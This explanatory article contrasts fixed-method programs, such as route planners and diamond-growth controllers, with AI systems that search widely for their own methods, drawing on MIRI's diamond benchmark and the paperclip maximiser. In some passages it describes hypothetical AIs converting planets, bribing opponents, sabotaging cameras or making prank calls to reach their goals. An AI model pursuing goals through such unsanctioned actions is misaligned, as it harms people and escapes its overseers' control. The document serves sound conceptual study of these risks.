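# Fixed-method programs and systems that search for ways to reach a goal

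## Where the question comes from

A fixed-method program reaches its result in a way its designers chose beforehand. For example, a route planner finds the quickest way along existing roads, without the option of building a bridge, and a factory controller keeps the machines on its line running, without the option of acquiring a second factory. Researchers contrast such programs with systems that search for any way to reach a given outcome, including ways their builders never thought of. Much of the worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns systems that search this widely, so it matters whether a programmer can reliably get an outcome with a fixed method or has to build a system that finds its own.

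A *method* is a way of bringing about a result, such as following a road or building a bridge. A program's *option set* is everything it can consider doing. Its *world model* is whatever it uses to predict the result of an option, which may be as simple as a table of road lengths. Its *objective* is the rule it uses to rank the predicted results, such as "fewer minutes is better". In a *search*, the program generates options, predicts the result of each, scores the results by the objective and keeps the best option. If A is the option set, M(a) is the result that the model predicts from option a, and U is the objective, then a complete search returns the option a in A for which U(M(a)) is highest.

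A fixed-method program can search in this sense, as route planners do. Its designers fixed A, M and U, all within one narrow task.

### A benchmark made of diamond

One compact version of the question appears in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, which Nate Soares wrote in late December 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to direct very capable AI systems. Soares compared AI safety to a Moon landing, in which safety engineering keeps the rocket from exploding and target selection picks the landing site. Alignment, MIRI's subject, studies how, in principle, to direct a powerful system towards a specific goal, much as celestial mechanics shows how to aim a rocket at a moving body. He thought the field was still at the stage before calculus, where the useful questions are idealised ones, such as how fast and at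 what angle to fire a cannonball so that it orbits a perfectly round Earth with no air.

Soares then offered a test of the field's progress. Suppose people had an extremely powerful computer with an internet connection, an automated factory and a great deal of money. If they could program it "to reliably achieve some simple goal (such as producing as much diamond as possible)", a large share of alignment research would be complete. He reasoned that much of the difficulty lies in understanding autonomous systems that are "stable, error-tolerant, and demonshtrably aligned with some goal", whatever the goal is. Similarly, the hard part of steering a rocket is sending it confidently in a chosen direction, and aiming it at a particular crater adds less difficulty. Soares claimed that whoever could build a diamond-making computer to order would know most of what alignment researchers need to know.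 He did not claim that the computer would be safe or share human goals.

### The exchange in the comments

One reader of the passage about diamonds asked whether Soares really meant that the path from "Clippy" to a finished friendly AI was shorter than the path from the AI of the time to Clippy.

Clippy is the nickname of the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and is intelligent enough to get them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gave the example its best-known form, in which a superintelligence with this goal transforms "first all of Earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had used the same image on a mailing list earlier that year. The machine has no malice towards people, but they are made of matter that it could turn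 into paperclips. Bostrom distinguished the ethical problems of superintelligence from those of existing automation, and later users of the example kept that distinction. In a discussion under *The idiot savant AI isn't an idiot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, someone had described a modest AI that runs a paperclip plant. A reply objected that "a true clippy does not run a factory" but converts the solar system, ending with the computer it runs on.

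The reader's surprise is understandable, because a safety researcher seemed to be describing the scenario that the field usually treats as a catastrophe as most of the way to success.

A reply in Soares's defence explained why that might be right. Only a small minority of the disasters that MIRI's researchers have in mind come from a system that reliably pursues a known and stable goal, because so much can go wrong earlier. Developers may not understand how a system encodes its goals, and so have to guess at them from outside. They may be able to set the goals only in an unsuitable form, such as rewards for a learning program. They may specify behaviour that is safe at first but becomes unsafe once the system modifies itself or its surroundings change. They may build a powerful optimiser, a system that pushes the world towards states that score highly on its objective, without noticing. Someone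 who could reliably and deliberately make a computer pursue diamond would have overcome nearly all of these problems. The remaining job would be to state human goals precisely enough, which the reader who had raised the question put at 20% of the work, admittedly as a lazy guess.

The history of the paperclip example supports this defence. According to the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* entry, many people thought the story was about an AI that somebody had told to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people gave the AI a different goal, but its internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to a human. A programmer who asks for diamond and gets a system that pursues diamond has therefore already avoided the failure Yudkowsky was describing.

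Another commenter argued that programming a computer to make lots of diamonds reliably does not create Clippy, for the same reason that programming Google Maps to find the shortest distance between two places does not. People write programs all the time to do some X without regard for human welfare, the commenter wrote, but they always write "do X using these methods" rather than "do X no matter what". Google Maps, for example, will not hack into the computers of construction equipment to get a bridge built and shorten the distance it reports.

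This is sensible, but it drew the reasonable objection that Soares's statement is very confusing if programming a computer to make diamond amounts to that. Engineers already know how to make a computer operate machinery and carry out a physical task by fixed methods, without intelligence, apart from the research and development needed. What does industrial automation have to do with alignment research?

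The complaint leaves a dilemma. If the computer may use methods that its programmers gave it, companies met the benchmark long ago, since computer-controlled plants already make synthetic diamond, and nobody considers those plants a milestone in alignment. If the computer has to find its own methods, the benchmark is as demanding as Soares intended, but the comparison with Google Maps no longer reassures anyone, because a machine that passed would differ from the paperclip maximiser mainly in making diamond instead of paperclips. Another reader had asked under the post whether anyone was close to meeting the benchmark. If programmed methods count, companies had met it decades earlier. On Soares's own account, nobody was close in 2015, because meeting it would be a major advance over what anyone then knew.

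### "Reliably" and "as much as possible"

The two readings differ on the meaning of a few words in Soares's sentence, beginning with "reliably". Anything reliable is reliable only over some range of circumstances. For example, a controller for a set of diamond presses holds temperature and pressure within limits and ejects the stones when they are ready. If the power stays on, the carbon arrives and the presses are sound, it may succeed on 999 runs out of 1,000, and its makers may fairly call it reliable.

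A wider range of circumstances might include the carbon supplier's bankruptcy or a power cut. The designers can prepare for the first by programming in an order to a second supplier, and for the second by installing a generator and a rule for starting it. Each addition extends the circumstances in which the factory keeps producing diamond, but each is still a method that a person thought of in advance. If something happens that the designers didn't foresee, such as the second supplier failing too or a new regulation barring the process, a well-made controller will stop and call an engineer. That is good behaviour in a factory, but it halts diamond production. For production to continue in circumstances that nobody foresaw, somebody or something has to work out a response when they arise. If the computer is to do that alone, it seems to need an option set that includes contracts and permits,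 and a world model that covers suppliers and officials as well as presses. This is an intuitive case rather than a proof, but it shows why "reliably" becomes much more demanding as the range of circumstances widens.

"As much as possible" has a similar gap, since it does not specify what is possible. The most a program can produce is the best result available within its option set. A controller that can only adjust the settings of ten presses makes as much diamond as possible when it finds the best settings. If it can also buy presses, the same words mean a larger amount. In general, if a set B contains every option in A and more, the best result in B is at least as good as the best in A. If B expands to include whatever is physically achievable, "as much as possible" comes to mean converting planets, as in Bostrom's example, even though the objective has not changed. The Google Maps commenter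 was relying on this, since "shortest" in a route planner means shortest among the routes that the program can represent.

Soares listed resources but did not state an option set. A controller for existing presses has little use for the internet and none for large sums of money, but a computer that decides for itself what to buy, whom to hire and what to learn can use both. His wording therefore fits a system that chooses its own methods much better than it fits automation, although the sentence by itself could describe either.

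A goal can have a definite end and still call for unlimited means. The older LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* entry describes an AI whose goal is to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The AI might convert all available mass into computing hardware. One proof is enough, but more hardware makes success likelier or quicker, and nothing in the option set rules out using it. The same would be true of a computer told to deliver a thousand carats a day, whatever the circumstances. Conversely, "as much diamond as these ten presses can make by Friday" includes a maximum and is harmless. The range of circumstances and the breadth of the option set distinguish the two readings more than a superlative does.

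### The diamond-maximiser problem

Diamond was already a standing example at MIRI when Soares used it. Earlier that year, Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) posed the open problem of writing a program that, when run on a physical computer far larger than anyone could ever build, would create about as much diamond as is physically possible for an agent. Yudkowsky allows unlimited computing power so that nobody can blame the difficulty on slow hardware.

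He chose diamond because it can be defined exactly in physical terms. He defined the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms that share covalent bonds with exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. The objective ranks histories of the universe by the total time that all carbon atoms spend with four such bonds, with each atom's time measured along its own path, as relativity requires. The text originally had "three" instead of "four", and was corrected after a reader named Malcolm Ocean queried it. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours make graphite, so a maximiser that followed the earlier formula would have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond.

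A goal this precise removes the complexity of human values from the problem, and Yudkowsky wanted to show how much difficulty is left. The program has to represent its computer as a physical object in the world it acts on, or it may fail to treat dropping an anvil on its own circuits as harmful. It has to keep its goal intact if it rewrites itself, and pass the goal on to any helpers it builds. It also has to work in a universe whose laws its programmers may not know, which leads to a problem Yudkowsky calls ontology identification. The goal refers to carbon atoms, but the system may learn a physics whose basic entities are something else, and the program then needs a way to tell which patterns in the new model count as carbon. Yudkowsky expects this one difficulty to remain even in a simplified version that places the computer outside the world it acts on and removes the puzzles about self-reference.

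A press controller never runs into the difficulty of ontology identification. Its designers wrote its world model and its objective in the same terms (temperatures, pressures and finished stones), and the program never replaces the model with a better one. The difficulty arises when a system improves its world model to find new ways of acting, as Yudkowsky's diamond-maximiser problem requires. That problem therefore belongs to the demanding reading of Soares's benchmark. It may not be a useful stepping stone, though. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented under Yudkowsky's page that he doubted it was much easier than the problem people really care about.

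Soares later clarified the problem in a reply to Alex Turner, another alignment researcher. Turner had sketched a way to train a system to seek diamonds by placing a diamond at the end of each of a long series of tasks and rewarding the system when it got there. Soares replied that the challenge is to build an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing, even if only in an unrealistic model with impossible amounts of computation, on the theory that whoever managed it would have learned how to point a thinking system at a target in general. An AI that makes a little diamond would not meet the challenge. Neither would one that probably makes a decent amount while spending much of its effort on other things, though he granted that this would be more progress. By that standard, a diamond factory does not count either, however much it produces. Turner answered that he had not claimed to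 solve the maximisation problem. He thinks a system that settles on maximising a single quantity is an unnatural thing to aim for and probably extremely hard to get, and that MIRI should not have chosen it as a subproblem.

In a separate discussion, an engineer raised a more practical objection: anyone who actually wants diamonds would give the computer a string of small jobs, such as planning the plant's layout to given requirements, ordering the equipment, comparing the day's construction with the drawings, and cleaning the machine. A defender of MIRI's approach agreed that a sane developer would work this way, using the weakest system that can do each job, and said that the diamond problem exists to make researchers less confused about optimisation and that nobody should build the maximiser. This answers the complaint about industrial automation, because it makes the benchmark a test of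 understanding rather than of output, but it leaves open how much can be done with small jobs. Cleaning a machine can be a fixed routine, but planning a plant means searching among layouts that nobody has drawn yet, and somebody has to decide which layouts, suppliers and permits the program may consider.

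## How a route planner and a factory controller work

The map determines which routes a route planner can consider. In 1956, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra designed the classic algorithm for searching a map. He demonstrated it on a new computer with a simplified map of 64 cities in the Netherlands. He stopped at 64 so that six binary digits would be enough to number them. The program could not plan a route through any city he had left out.

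Dijkstra (1959), in *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs*, treated a map as a set of points, some of which are joined by branches of known length. His algorithm finds the shortest paths from the starting point in order of increasing length. At any moment, some points have a final distance from the start, points one branch away from those have a provisional distance, and the rest have none yet. The algorithm repeatedly takes the point with the smallest provisional distance, makes that distance final, and checks whether the point's branches give a shorter route to any of its neighbours. It stops when the distance to the destination is final.

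Suppose a map has four roads: A–C of length 4, C–B of length 5, A–D of length 3 and D–B of length 8. A user asks for the shortest way from A to B.

1. The program gives A a final distance of 0. The roads out of A give C a provisional distance of 4 and D a provisional distance of 3.
2. D has the smaller number, so 3 becomes final. Any other way to D would have to begin with the road to C, which already has a length of 4, and no road has a negative length. The road from D gives B a provisional distance of 3 + 8 = 11.
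3. C comes next, and 4 becomes final. The road from C to B gives a distance of 4 + 5 = 9, which replaces the 11.
4. B's distance of 9 becomes final and the program stops. It has recorded that it reached B from C, and C from A, so it returns A–C–B.

A simpler program that always drove to the nearest town would have gone to D and travelled 11. Dijkstra's algorithm also looked at D first, but it kept the other route as an option until it could rule one out by comparing distances. This is a real search, and it finds the best route on the map without listing every route.

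### Adding a bridge to the map

The same code gives different answers when somebody changes the map.

| Map | Distances in the order they become final | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The four roads | D 3, C 4, B 9 | A–C–B, 9 |
| C–B closed | D 3, C 4, B 11 | A–D–B, 11 |
| C–B and D–B closed | D 3, C 4 | No route |
| All roads open, and "build a bridge A–B" with a travel length of 2 | B 2 | The bridge, 2 |
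| The same, with a charge of 1,000 for construction | D 3, C 4, B 9 | A–C–B, 9 |
| C–B and D–B closed, and the bridge with its charge | D 3, C 4, B 1,002 | The bridge, 1,002 |

Dijkstra assumed that at least one path joins any two points, so his original method did not include the answer "no route". Modern versions drop the assumption. They stop and give that answer when there are no more points they can reach.

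Once the map contains a free bridge, the program returns it immediately, without examining any road out of C or D. This requires no change to the algorithm and no added goal of building bridges. The planner did not propose a bridge earlier because the map did not contain one, and then because the bridge cost too much. *Graph Searching*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes first defining the space to search and then applying a search algorithm to it. Another section, *Problem Solving as Search*, distinguishes this kind of search, which a route planner does entirely on its map, from searching in the world, as when a robot lifts cushions to look for keys.

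Leaving the bridge off the map and adding a large penalty for using it give the same answer while the roads are open, but the penalty keeps the program from choosing the bridge only if another route has a lower total. The bridge has a travel length of 2, so any penalty above 7 brings its total to more than 9 and makes A–C–B the better choice. When both roads into B are closed, the bridge has the lowest total of the routes left, and the program returns it even at 1,002. If the designers never want the program to propose a bridge, they have to keep bridges out of its option set.

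Whether the planner returns the bridge also depends on its objective. It ranks routes for one journey, so it counts the whole construction cost against a single trip. The bridge saves 7 per trip, so the savings cover that cost on the 143rd trip. A planner that ranked routes by their total cost over a year's traffic could therefore return the bridge with the same map and the same construction charge.

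The program stores the bridge as two towns and a number, just as it stores a road, and the word "build" has no meaning in the code. A person had to work out that a bridge was possible there, how long the crossing would be and what it would cost. The program could not have proposed the bridge if nobody had entered it. Its output is only a list of towns, so returning a route that includes the bridge doesn't build it.

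### A planner that finds its own bridges

Programmers can also write a general rule for making crossings and let the search determine where to use it. Baritone (2018), a route planner for the video game Minecraft, does this with a modified version of A*, a relative of Dijkstra's algorithm that also estimates the distance still to go. Minecraft's world is made of blocks that a player can break or place, and Baritone includes both actions among the steps of a path. To save materials, it adds a penalty for placing a block, one second by default, so it may take a short detour rather than build a bridge but still build one if the detour is long. Breaking a block takes longer with weaker tools, so Baritone may tunnel through a stone barrier if the player has a good diamond pickaxe but climb over it if the pickaxe is wooden. Users can also turn off block breaking altogether.

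Baritone's programmers supplied a type of step for building bridges, the conditions for taking it and a weight for comparing routes. The search combines these steps into a bridge that none of the programmers may have pictured, but it can use only the steps they wrote. In 2018 the project listed boats and horses among the features that Baritone might never have, so the program would not have planned a boat trip across even a wide lake.

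This makes the distinction between given and discovered methods less clear than the bridge on the four-town map suggests. A person wrote the step "put down a block", but the program found the bridge. How much a search can discover depends on how general its steps are and how freely it can combine them. Baritone's steps all concern moving a character through blocks. A system whose steps included sending messages and spending money could make far more varied plans, even with a similar algorithm, if it could predict the steps' results.

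### Growing diamond from gas

A factory controller can work without searching. Synthetic diamond can be made in a press or grown from gas by chemical vapour deposition. *Diamond thin films* (May and Zulkharnay, 2025) describes the usual arrangement for growing it from gas. A small seed diamond, or another suitable base, sits on a heated stage in a vacuum chamber at 700–1,000 °C. Hydrogen containing a few per cent of methane flows over it at a pressure of 20–300 torr, well below the 760 torr of ordinary air. A hot metal filament or a microwave discharge breaks up the gas molecules.

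The loose hydrogen atoms then pull other hydrogen atoms off the diamond's surface, leaving vacant sites. Usually another hydrogen atom fills the site, but occasionally a fragment of methane attaches instead, and its carbon can join the crystal. Hydrogen also strips away carbon that has settled in the wrong form, such as graphite, about 20 times faster than it strips away diamond. Growth therefore needs a supply of carbon and active hydrogen as well as the right temperature.

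Imagine a simple controller that looks after the temperature. It has a thermometer, a heater under the stage and a target of 850 °C. An engineer has chosen a base power that normally keeps the stage close to the target, along with this rule:

heater power = base power + 5 watts per degree × (target temperature − measured temperature)

If the thermometer reads 830 °C, the gap is 20 degrees and the controller supplies 100 watts more than the base power. At 840 °C it supplies 50 watts more, and at 856 °C it supplies 30 watts less. The controller repeats the calculation every second or so. Engineers call this proportional control. It is one of the simplest forms of feedback, in which a device measures the effect of its actions and corrects itself.

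The controller can cope with disturbances that nobody listed for it. If the coolant runs colder than usual or the seed is unusually thick, the temperature drifts and the power changes to compensate. The controller doesn't need to identify the cause, because its calculation uses only the size of the gap. But the correction can be incomplete. If a change in the coolant means the stage needs 60 watts more than the base power, the rule supplies those extra 60 watts only while the stage is 12 degrees too cold, so the temperature settles near 838 °C. Engineers usually solve this by adding a term that grows as long as a gap persists, which makes the controller better at holding a temperature but doesn't change its function.

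To choose the figure of 5 watts per degree well, an engineer needs to know how strongly power affects temperature in the equipment. If the figure is too small, the correction is weak, and if it is too large, the temperature may swing back and forth around the target. *Homoepitaxy Growth of Single Crystal Diamond under 300 torr Pressure* gives measured curves relating power to temperature in a microwave reactor at several pressures between 200 and 300 torr, along with the slope of each curve. An engineer can use such a curve to predict how a change in power will affect the temperature, but the finished controller needs only the number the engineer derived from it.

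### When the methane runs out

If the methane cylinder empties while the hydrogen keeps flowing and the heater stays on, the controller keeps holding the stage at 850 °C, but no new diamond forms. The crystal might even shrink a little, because active hydrogen also slowly removes diamond. The temperature record still looks like that of a perfect run. The controller receives a temperature and sets a power, and nothing in it represents methane, carbon or diamond.

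Laboratories create similar conditions on purpose. *The Influence of Process Parameters on Hydrogen-Terminated Diamond* describes growing diamond for eight hours at 950–980 °C, then turning off the methane and etching the surface with hydrogen for half an hour at 900 °C. *Indirect overgrowth as a synthesis route for superior diamond nano sensors* describes heating the sample holder to 700 °C with a graphite heater, then exposing the sample to a hydrogen plasma for five minutes before adding methane. Both procedures include a stage when the temperature is on target but no diamond is growing, so a correct temperature is poor evidence of growth.

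People therefore check the diamond in other ways. *Microwave power and chamber pressure studies for single-crystalline diamond film growth* (2024) monitored the surface temperature with a pyrometer, which measures temperature from the radiation an object gives off, and examined the films with three kinds of microscope.

Real controllers can do much more than the one in the example. *Apparatus and method for diamond production*, a patent by Hemley, Mao and colleagues assigned to the Carnegie Institution of Washington, describes one that also uses a pyrometer to measure the temperature of the diamond's growing surface to within 1 °C. The controller can adjust the microwave power, the flow and temperature of the coolant, and the flow of the gases to keep temperature differences across the surface below 20 °C, because larger differences can spoil a single crystal. If these adjustments are not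 enough, growth stops so that a person or a robotic mechanism can move the diamond in its holder, and then starts again. Another version has a motor that lowers the diamond while it grows.

This controller can also finish the job when the diamond reaches a chosen thickness, so it has a modest representation of the product. Hemley and colleagues allow the thickness to be either measured or estimated from the running time and the known growth rate. If the methane cylinder ran empty, a controller that relied on running time would finish on schedule with a stone that had stopped growing hours earlier, unless something else detected the fault. A controller that measured the thickness would keep running because the diamond would never reach the chosen thickness. Even with better information about the diamond, the controller could not obtain more methane unless an engineer added a valve that opens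 a second cylinder.

In the terms of MIRI's diamond benchmark, the simple controller reliably holds a temperature, but it reliably makes diamond only while people maintain the other conditions for growth.

### Who fixed what

A formal definition of a search problem helps show each program's limits. *State-Space Search* (Helmert, 2019) lists six ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, a cost for each action, the transitions that link one state to another, a starting state and a set of goal states. On the road map, the states are towns and the actions are drives along particular roads. The option set is every sequence of drives that the transitions allow from A. The transitions are also the main part of the world model because they specify where each drive ends. The objective is to reach B, the goal state, at the lowest total cost.

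The transitions are part of both the option set and the world model, so adding the bridge changed both. The prediction that building a bridge costs 1,000 also belongs to the world model, but counting that cost against a route is a choice about the objective.

| | Route planner | Simple temperature controller |
|---|---|---|
| Option set | All routes along roads on the map. The designers decided to include only roads, and map-makers entered them. | All heater powers from zero to the maximum. The engineers fixed the range when they chose the heater and connected nothing else. |
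| World model | The roads, their lengths and any closures. Map-makers supply these, and the designers wrote the rule that adds up the lengths. | No separate model in the program. The engineers used their own knowledge when they chose the base power and the 5 watts per degree. |
| Objective | The shortest total length. The designers chose this rule, and the user enters the start and the destination. | A small gap between the measured temperature and 850 °C. The engineers chose the target because diamond grows at that temperature. |

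The three terms fit the planner better than the controller. The planner predicts and compares the lengths of different routes as it runs, while the controller follows a rule for which engineers compared the power settings in advance. The controller's "objective" describes what that rule is for, and engineers and philosophers have argued about whether this makes a feedback device purposeful. A planner could also work without searching if somebody stored its answer for every pair of towns in a table.

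Much can still change in a fixed-method program. Map-makers add new roads, users enter new destinations, and an operator can raise the target temperature to 900 °C. People, or data feeds that people set up, make these changes by filling in fields that the designers provided. The route planner has a field for the length of a road but none for the price of steel, and it cannot create one.

A fixed method can therefore both search and respond to obstacles. The controller, for example, adjusts to cold coolant without help. The planner responds to obstacles only if they are added to its map. If a landslide blocks C–B and nobody reports it, the program will keep recommending A–C–B. Baritone combines search with adjustment while following the same steps throughout. It usually has information only about the terrain near the player, so it plans one stretch at a time and calculates the next as the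 current one is about to end.

The planner and the controller fail differently when none of their available actions can produce the intended result. If both roads into B are closed and the map shows no bridge, the planner reports that there is no route, because its objective includes reaching B, which is what the user wants. If the methane cylinder is empty, the controller reports nothing unusual, because its engineers gave it a temperature to hold as a proxy for diamond growth. Somebody has to find a ferry or call a methane supplier, since neither program has such an action in its option set.

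## Choosing actions by their predicted results

Unlike the simple temperature controller, the route planner compares options as it runs. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, calls a system that chooses this way a *consequentialist*, meaning that it does X because it forecasts that X will lead to an outcome Y that it prefers. In ethics, the word refers to a theory about which actions are right, but here it only describes how a system chooses what to do.

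In the notation for a complete search, a consequentialist picks the option a in A with the highest U(M(a)), so its choice depends on the option set A, the world model M and the objective U. For example, people often infer that a paperclip maximiser would make itself more intelligent if it could. Arbital lists the assumptions behind this inference: the machine can predict what happens if it improves itself and if it doesn't, it predicts more paperclips if it does, and it ranks outcomes by paperclips and acts on the ranking. The inference would fail if the world model couldn't represent the machine's own intelligence, even if the objective were to maximise paperclips.

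Forecasts are usually uncertain, and then a ranking of outcomes isn't enough. The system needs a number for each outcome, so that it can weigh good results against their chances. It picks the option with the highest expected value:

EU(a) = sum over all outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that the world model gives to outcome o if the system takes option a. Suppose a side road always takes 30 minutes, while the motorway takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 60 on the fifth. For a driver whose U is minus the number of minutes, the motorway scores 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−60) = −28, which is better than the side road's −30. But a driver who would miss a train after a 60-minute journey might count that journey as −160, which lowers the motorway's score to −48 and makes the side road the better choice. The two drivers choose different roads even though they rank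 the three journey times in the same order.

### Working backwards from the goal

The formula specifies which option a consequentialist picks, but not how it finds that option. Dijkstra's algorithm works forwards from the starting point. Another approach, *backward chaining*, starts from the desired outcome, finds an event that would bring it about, then finds what would bring about that event, and so on until it reaches something the system can do now.

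Yudkowsky's *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (2007) describes a 1970 experiment in which chimpanzees chose an action by its predicted result. Researchers put food in a locked transparent box, the key to that box in a second locked box, the key to the second in a third, and so on through five boxes. They mixed in another series of five that led to no food. A chimpanzee then had to choose between two keys, one for each series. Neither key opened the box with the food, so the animal had to trace the chain from the food back to the right key, which chimpanzees can learn to do. Yudkowsky knew of no non-primate species that could, though a commenter proposed crows, octopuses, whales and dolphins.

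### Narrow consequentialists

Arbital counts a chess program that searches far ahead as a consequentialist. Its option set is the legal moves, and its world model is the rules of chess plus an assumption about the opponent's reply, usually that it will be the worst one for the program. Its objective ranks the resulting positions. Suppose one move captures a knight, worth 3 points by the usual count, but lets the opponent take a queen, worth 9. Another move leads to no captures by either side. A program that searches only its own move takes the knight. A program that also searches the opponent's reply predicts that taking the knight would lead to a net loss of 6 points, so it chooses the other move.

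The route planner fits the formula just as well, so it is also a consequentialist within the domain of roads. Google Maps and the diamond-making computer would both choose actions by their predicted results, so this cannot be what separates them in the dispute. They must differ in how many kinds of action they can consider (the width of A) and how much of the world they can predict (the width of M).

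Some people doubt that programs as narrow as chess engines pursue goals. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a chess program doesn't seek out extra games to win more, or try to bait weak opponents into mistakes. It argues that "trying to win" is a poor description of the program, because many different objectives would produce the same play on the board but quite different behaviour away from it. A member of MIRI's staff replied that chess systems are safe because they have so few possible outputs that a person could generate and check them all in advance, and that their safety has nothing to do with whether they pursue goals. The poster then argued that the narrowness of the training is what matters, since a language model could become good at chess without gaining any desire to win.

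Much of this disagreement comes from asking about cases where U is undefined. A chess program's objective scores only the positions that its world model can represent, so it gives no score to winning by bribing the referee. "Trying to win" accurately describes what the program does on the board, but has no defined meaning beyond it. Anyone who widens A and M must therefore also extend U, and there is more than one way to do so.

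### From a chess move to a carton of milk

People regularly make plans that cross from one field to another. In Arbital's example, a person makes a chess move to win a game and thereby a tournament, then uses the prize money to rent a car and drive to a supermarket for milk. A chess program's world model stops at the end of the game, so the program could never choose a move in order to get milk. Arbital calls this kind of planning *cross-domain* consequentialism and describes it as a critical part of human intelligence.

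A chain of events that leads to a win can also start outside the game. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, selects moves that it predicts will lead to a winning position. Another Arbital entry, *General intelligence*, observes that a prank phone call the night before would also have made a winning position more likely, by leaving Lee tired. AlphaGo could not have found that plan, because finding it requires predicting that a ringing phone wakes people, that interrupted sleep leaves them tired, and that tired people play worse.

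To plan with new kinds of actions, a system needs both the ability to take them and a world model that predicts their effects. If AlphaGo were given a phone but otherwise left unchanged, its world model would predict no effect on the board from any call, so the program would have no basis for choosing to make one. A system that understood phones and sleep perfectly but could only place stones on a board could not use that knowledge.

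A system that chooses actions by their predicted results can behave very differently under the same objective, depending on which actions it considers. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a game of chess against a physical opponent across a table, including bribing the opponent with candy, switching pieces when nobody is looking and sabotaging the cameras to make the opponent look like a cheat. The rules of chess exclude all of these, but they fully describe what can happen only in the abstract game.

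### Repeating what worked before

Arbital uses the term *pseudoconsequentialist* for systems that seem to choose actions for their results but don't predict anything. Natural selection is the largest example. It is roughly true that spiders spin webs because webs catch prey, but no part of natural selection predicts that a web will catch a fly. Spiders whose genes produced useful webs left more offspring, so those genes spread.

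The causal chain from an action to its result can be very long. Yudkowsky traces one from a squirrel eating a nut, through digestion, stored fat and surviving the winter, to mating and the birth of young months later. Squirrels cannot follow that chain, but natural selection can still favor eating nuts because it works through the actual consequences, a process that takes millions of years and a great many deaths. Natural selection depends on the future resembling the past. In the environment where human genes evolved, sex reliably led to children. Birth control broke that link, and the genes did not adjust because selection had shaped them under the old conditions.

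A rat may learn a maze as a series of turns that previously led to food. It will reach the food for as long as the maze stays the same, but if somebody moves a wall, the same turns will lead it into a dead end. A rat that had learned the layout could work out another route. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), illustrates the difference with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual trips, but she struggles whenever she has to drive somewhere new.

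Arbital's third case is a program that learns to play Pong, a video game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The program may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle. Training could have strengthened whatever responses came before a win. This was a conjecture, but researchers have since changed the game and observed how trained programs play it.

In standard Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves up if the ball is above its paddle and down if the ball is below, so its position is a good clue to the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a program that completely outplayed this opponent but could not return the ball once the researchers made the opponent invisible. The change would hardly affect a person, who could still see the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are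 not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe a variant in which the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving away from it. They tested several kinds of trained program on about 30 altered versions of 17 Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. Every kind did significantly worse overall, though one, IMPALA, still scored above the human level on average.

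*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes another Pong program, which won more than 95% of its games, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. Because the ball and the opponent always moved in the same way, the program's output while it lined up the shot depended on little except the position of its own paddle.

These results show which features of the screen a program responds to, but they do not rule out that it makes forecasts. It could be forecasting badly, for example by using the opponent's paddle to predict where the ball will go. The route planner makes explicit predictions and still goes wrong when its map is out of date. But a map-maker can correct it with a single entry, whereas correcting a Pong program that has only learned responses takes more training, and correcting an evolved response takes more generations of natural selection.

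The temperature controller is a pseudoconsequentialist, although engineers predicted its effects in advance, whereas natural selection relies on trial and error. Arbital describes an air conditioner similarly, as an artefact that somebody selected because running it would produce cold air.

### Optimisation power in bits

Natural selection and a chess program both reach results that would be very unlikely by chance, and Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a way to put a number on this. List every possible outcome and rank them by the system's preferences. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached, and divide by the total. The smaller the share, the more the system has achieved:

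optimisation power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

The score is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that match or beat the result. A result that only 1 in 1,024 outcomes match or beat scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. If some outcomes are more likely than others without any optimisation, the share can be calculated from their probabilities instead of a simple count.

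| Result reached | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Second best of eight outcomes | 2 in 8 | 2 |
| Best of 1,024 outcomes | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| The one shortest route through 40 junctions, with two choices at each | 1 in about 1.1 trillion | 40 |
| Ten million binary digits, all the same | 2 in 2^10,000,000 | 9,999,999 |
| A coin that does not land heads | About 1 in 2 | About 1 |

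The route planner's 40 bits already suggest that a high score does not require breadth. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave a stronger example, the string of identical digits. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so printing either scores almost ten million bits, even though a few lines of code can do it. A pleasant song in a file of the same length would score fewer bits because far more files would qualify, yet producing one seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that printing identical digits looks easy only because people see the short program at once. It would be practically impossible for someone who had to try strings at random and learned only whether each one passed.

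This measure can also give a low score to a system that uses physics and engineering on an enormous scale. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then surrounds a star with machinery to power a search of the universe for any sign that it was tricked. By this measure it has achieved about one bit, less than the planner achieves at two junctions.

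The score also depends on which outcomes are counted. If a map-maker adds a trillion very long detours, the planner's score rises by about one bit even though the planner returns the same route. And since the measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, it does not show how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* describes a problem where half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of 1. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01.

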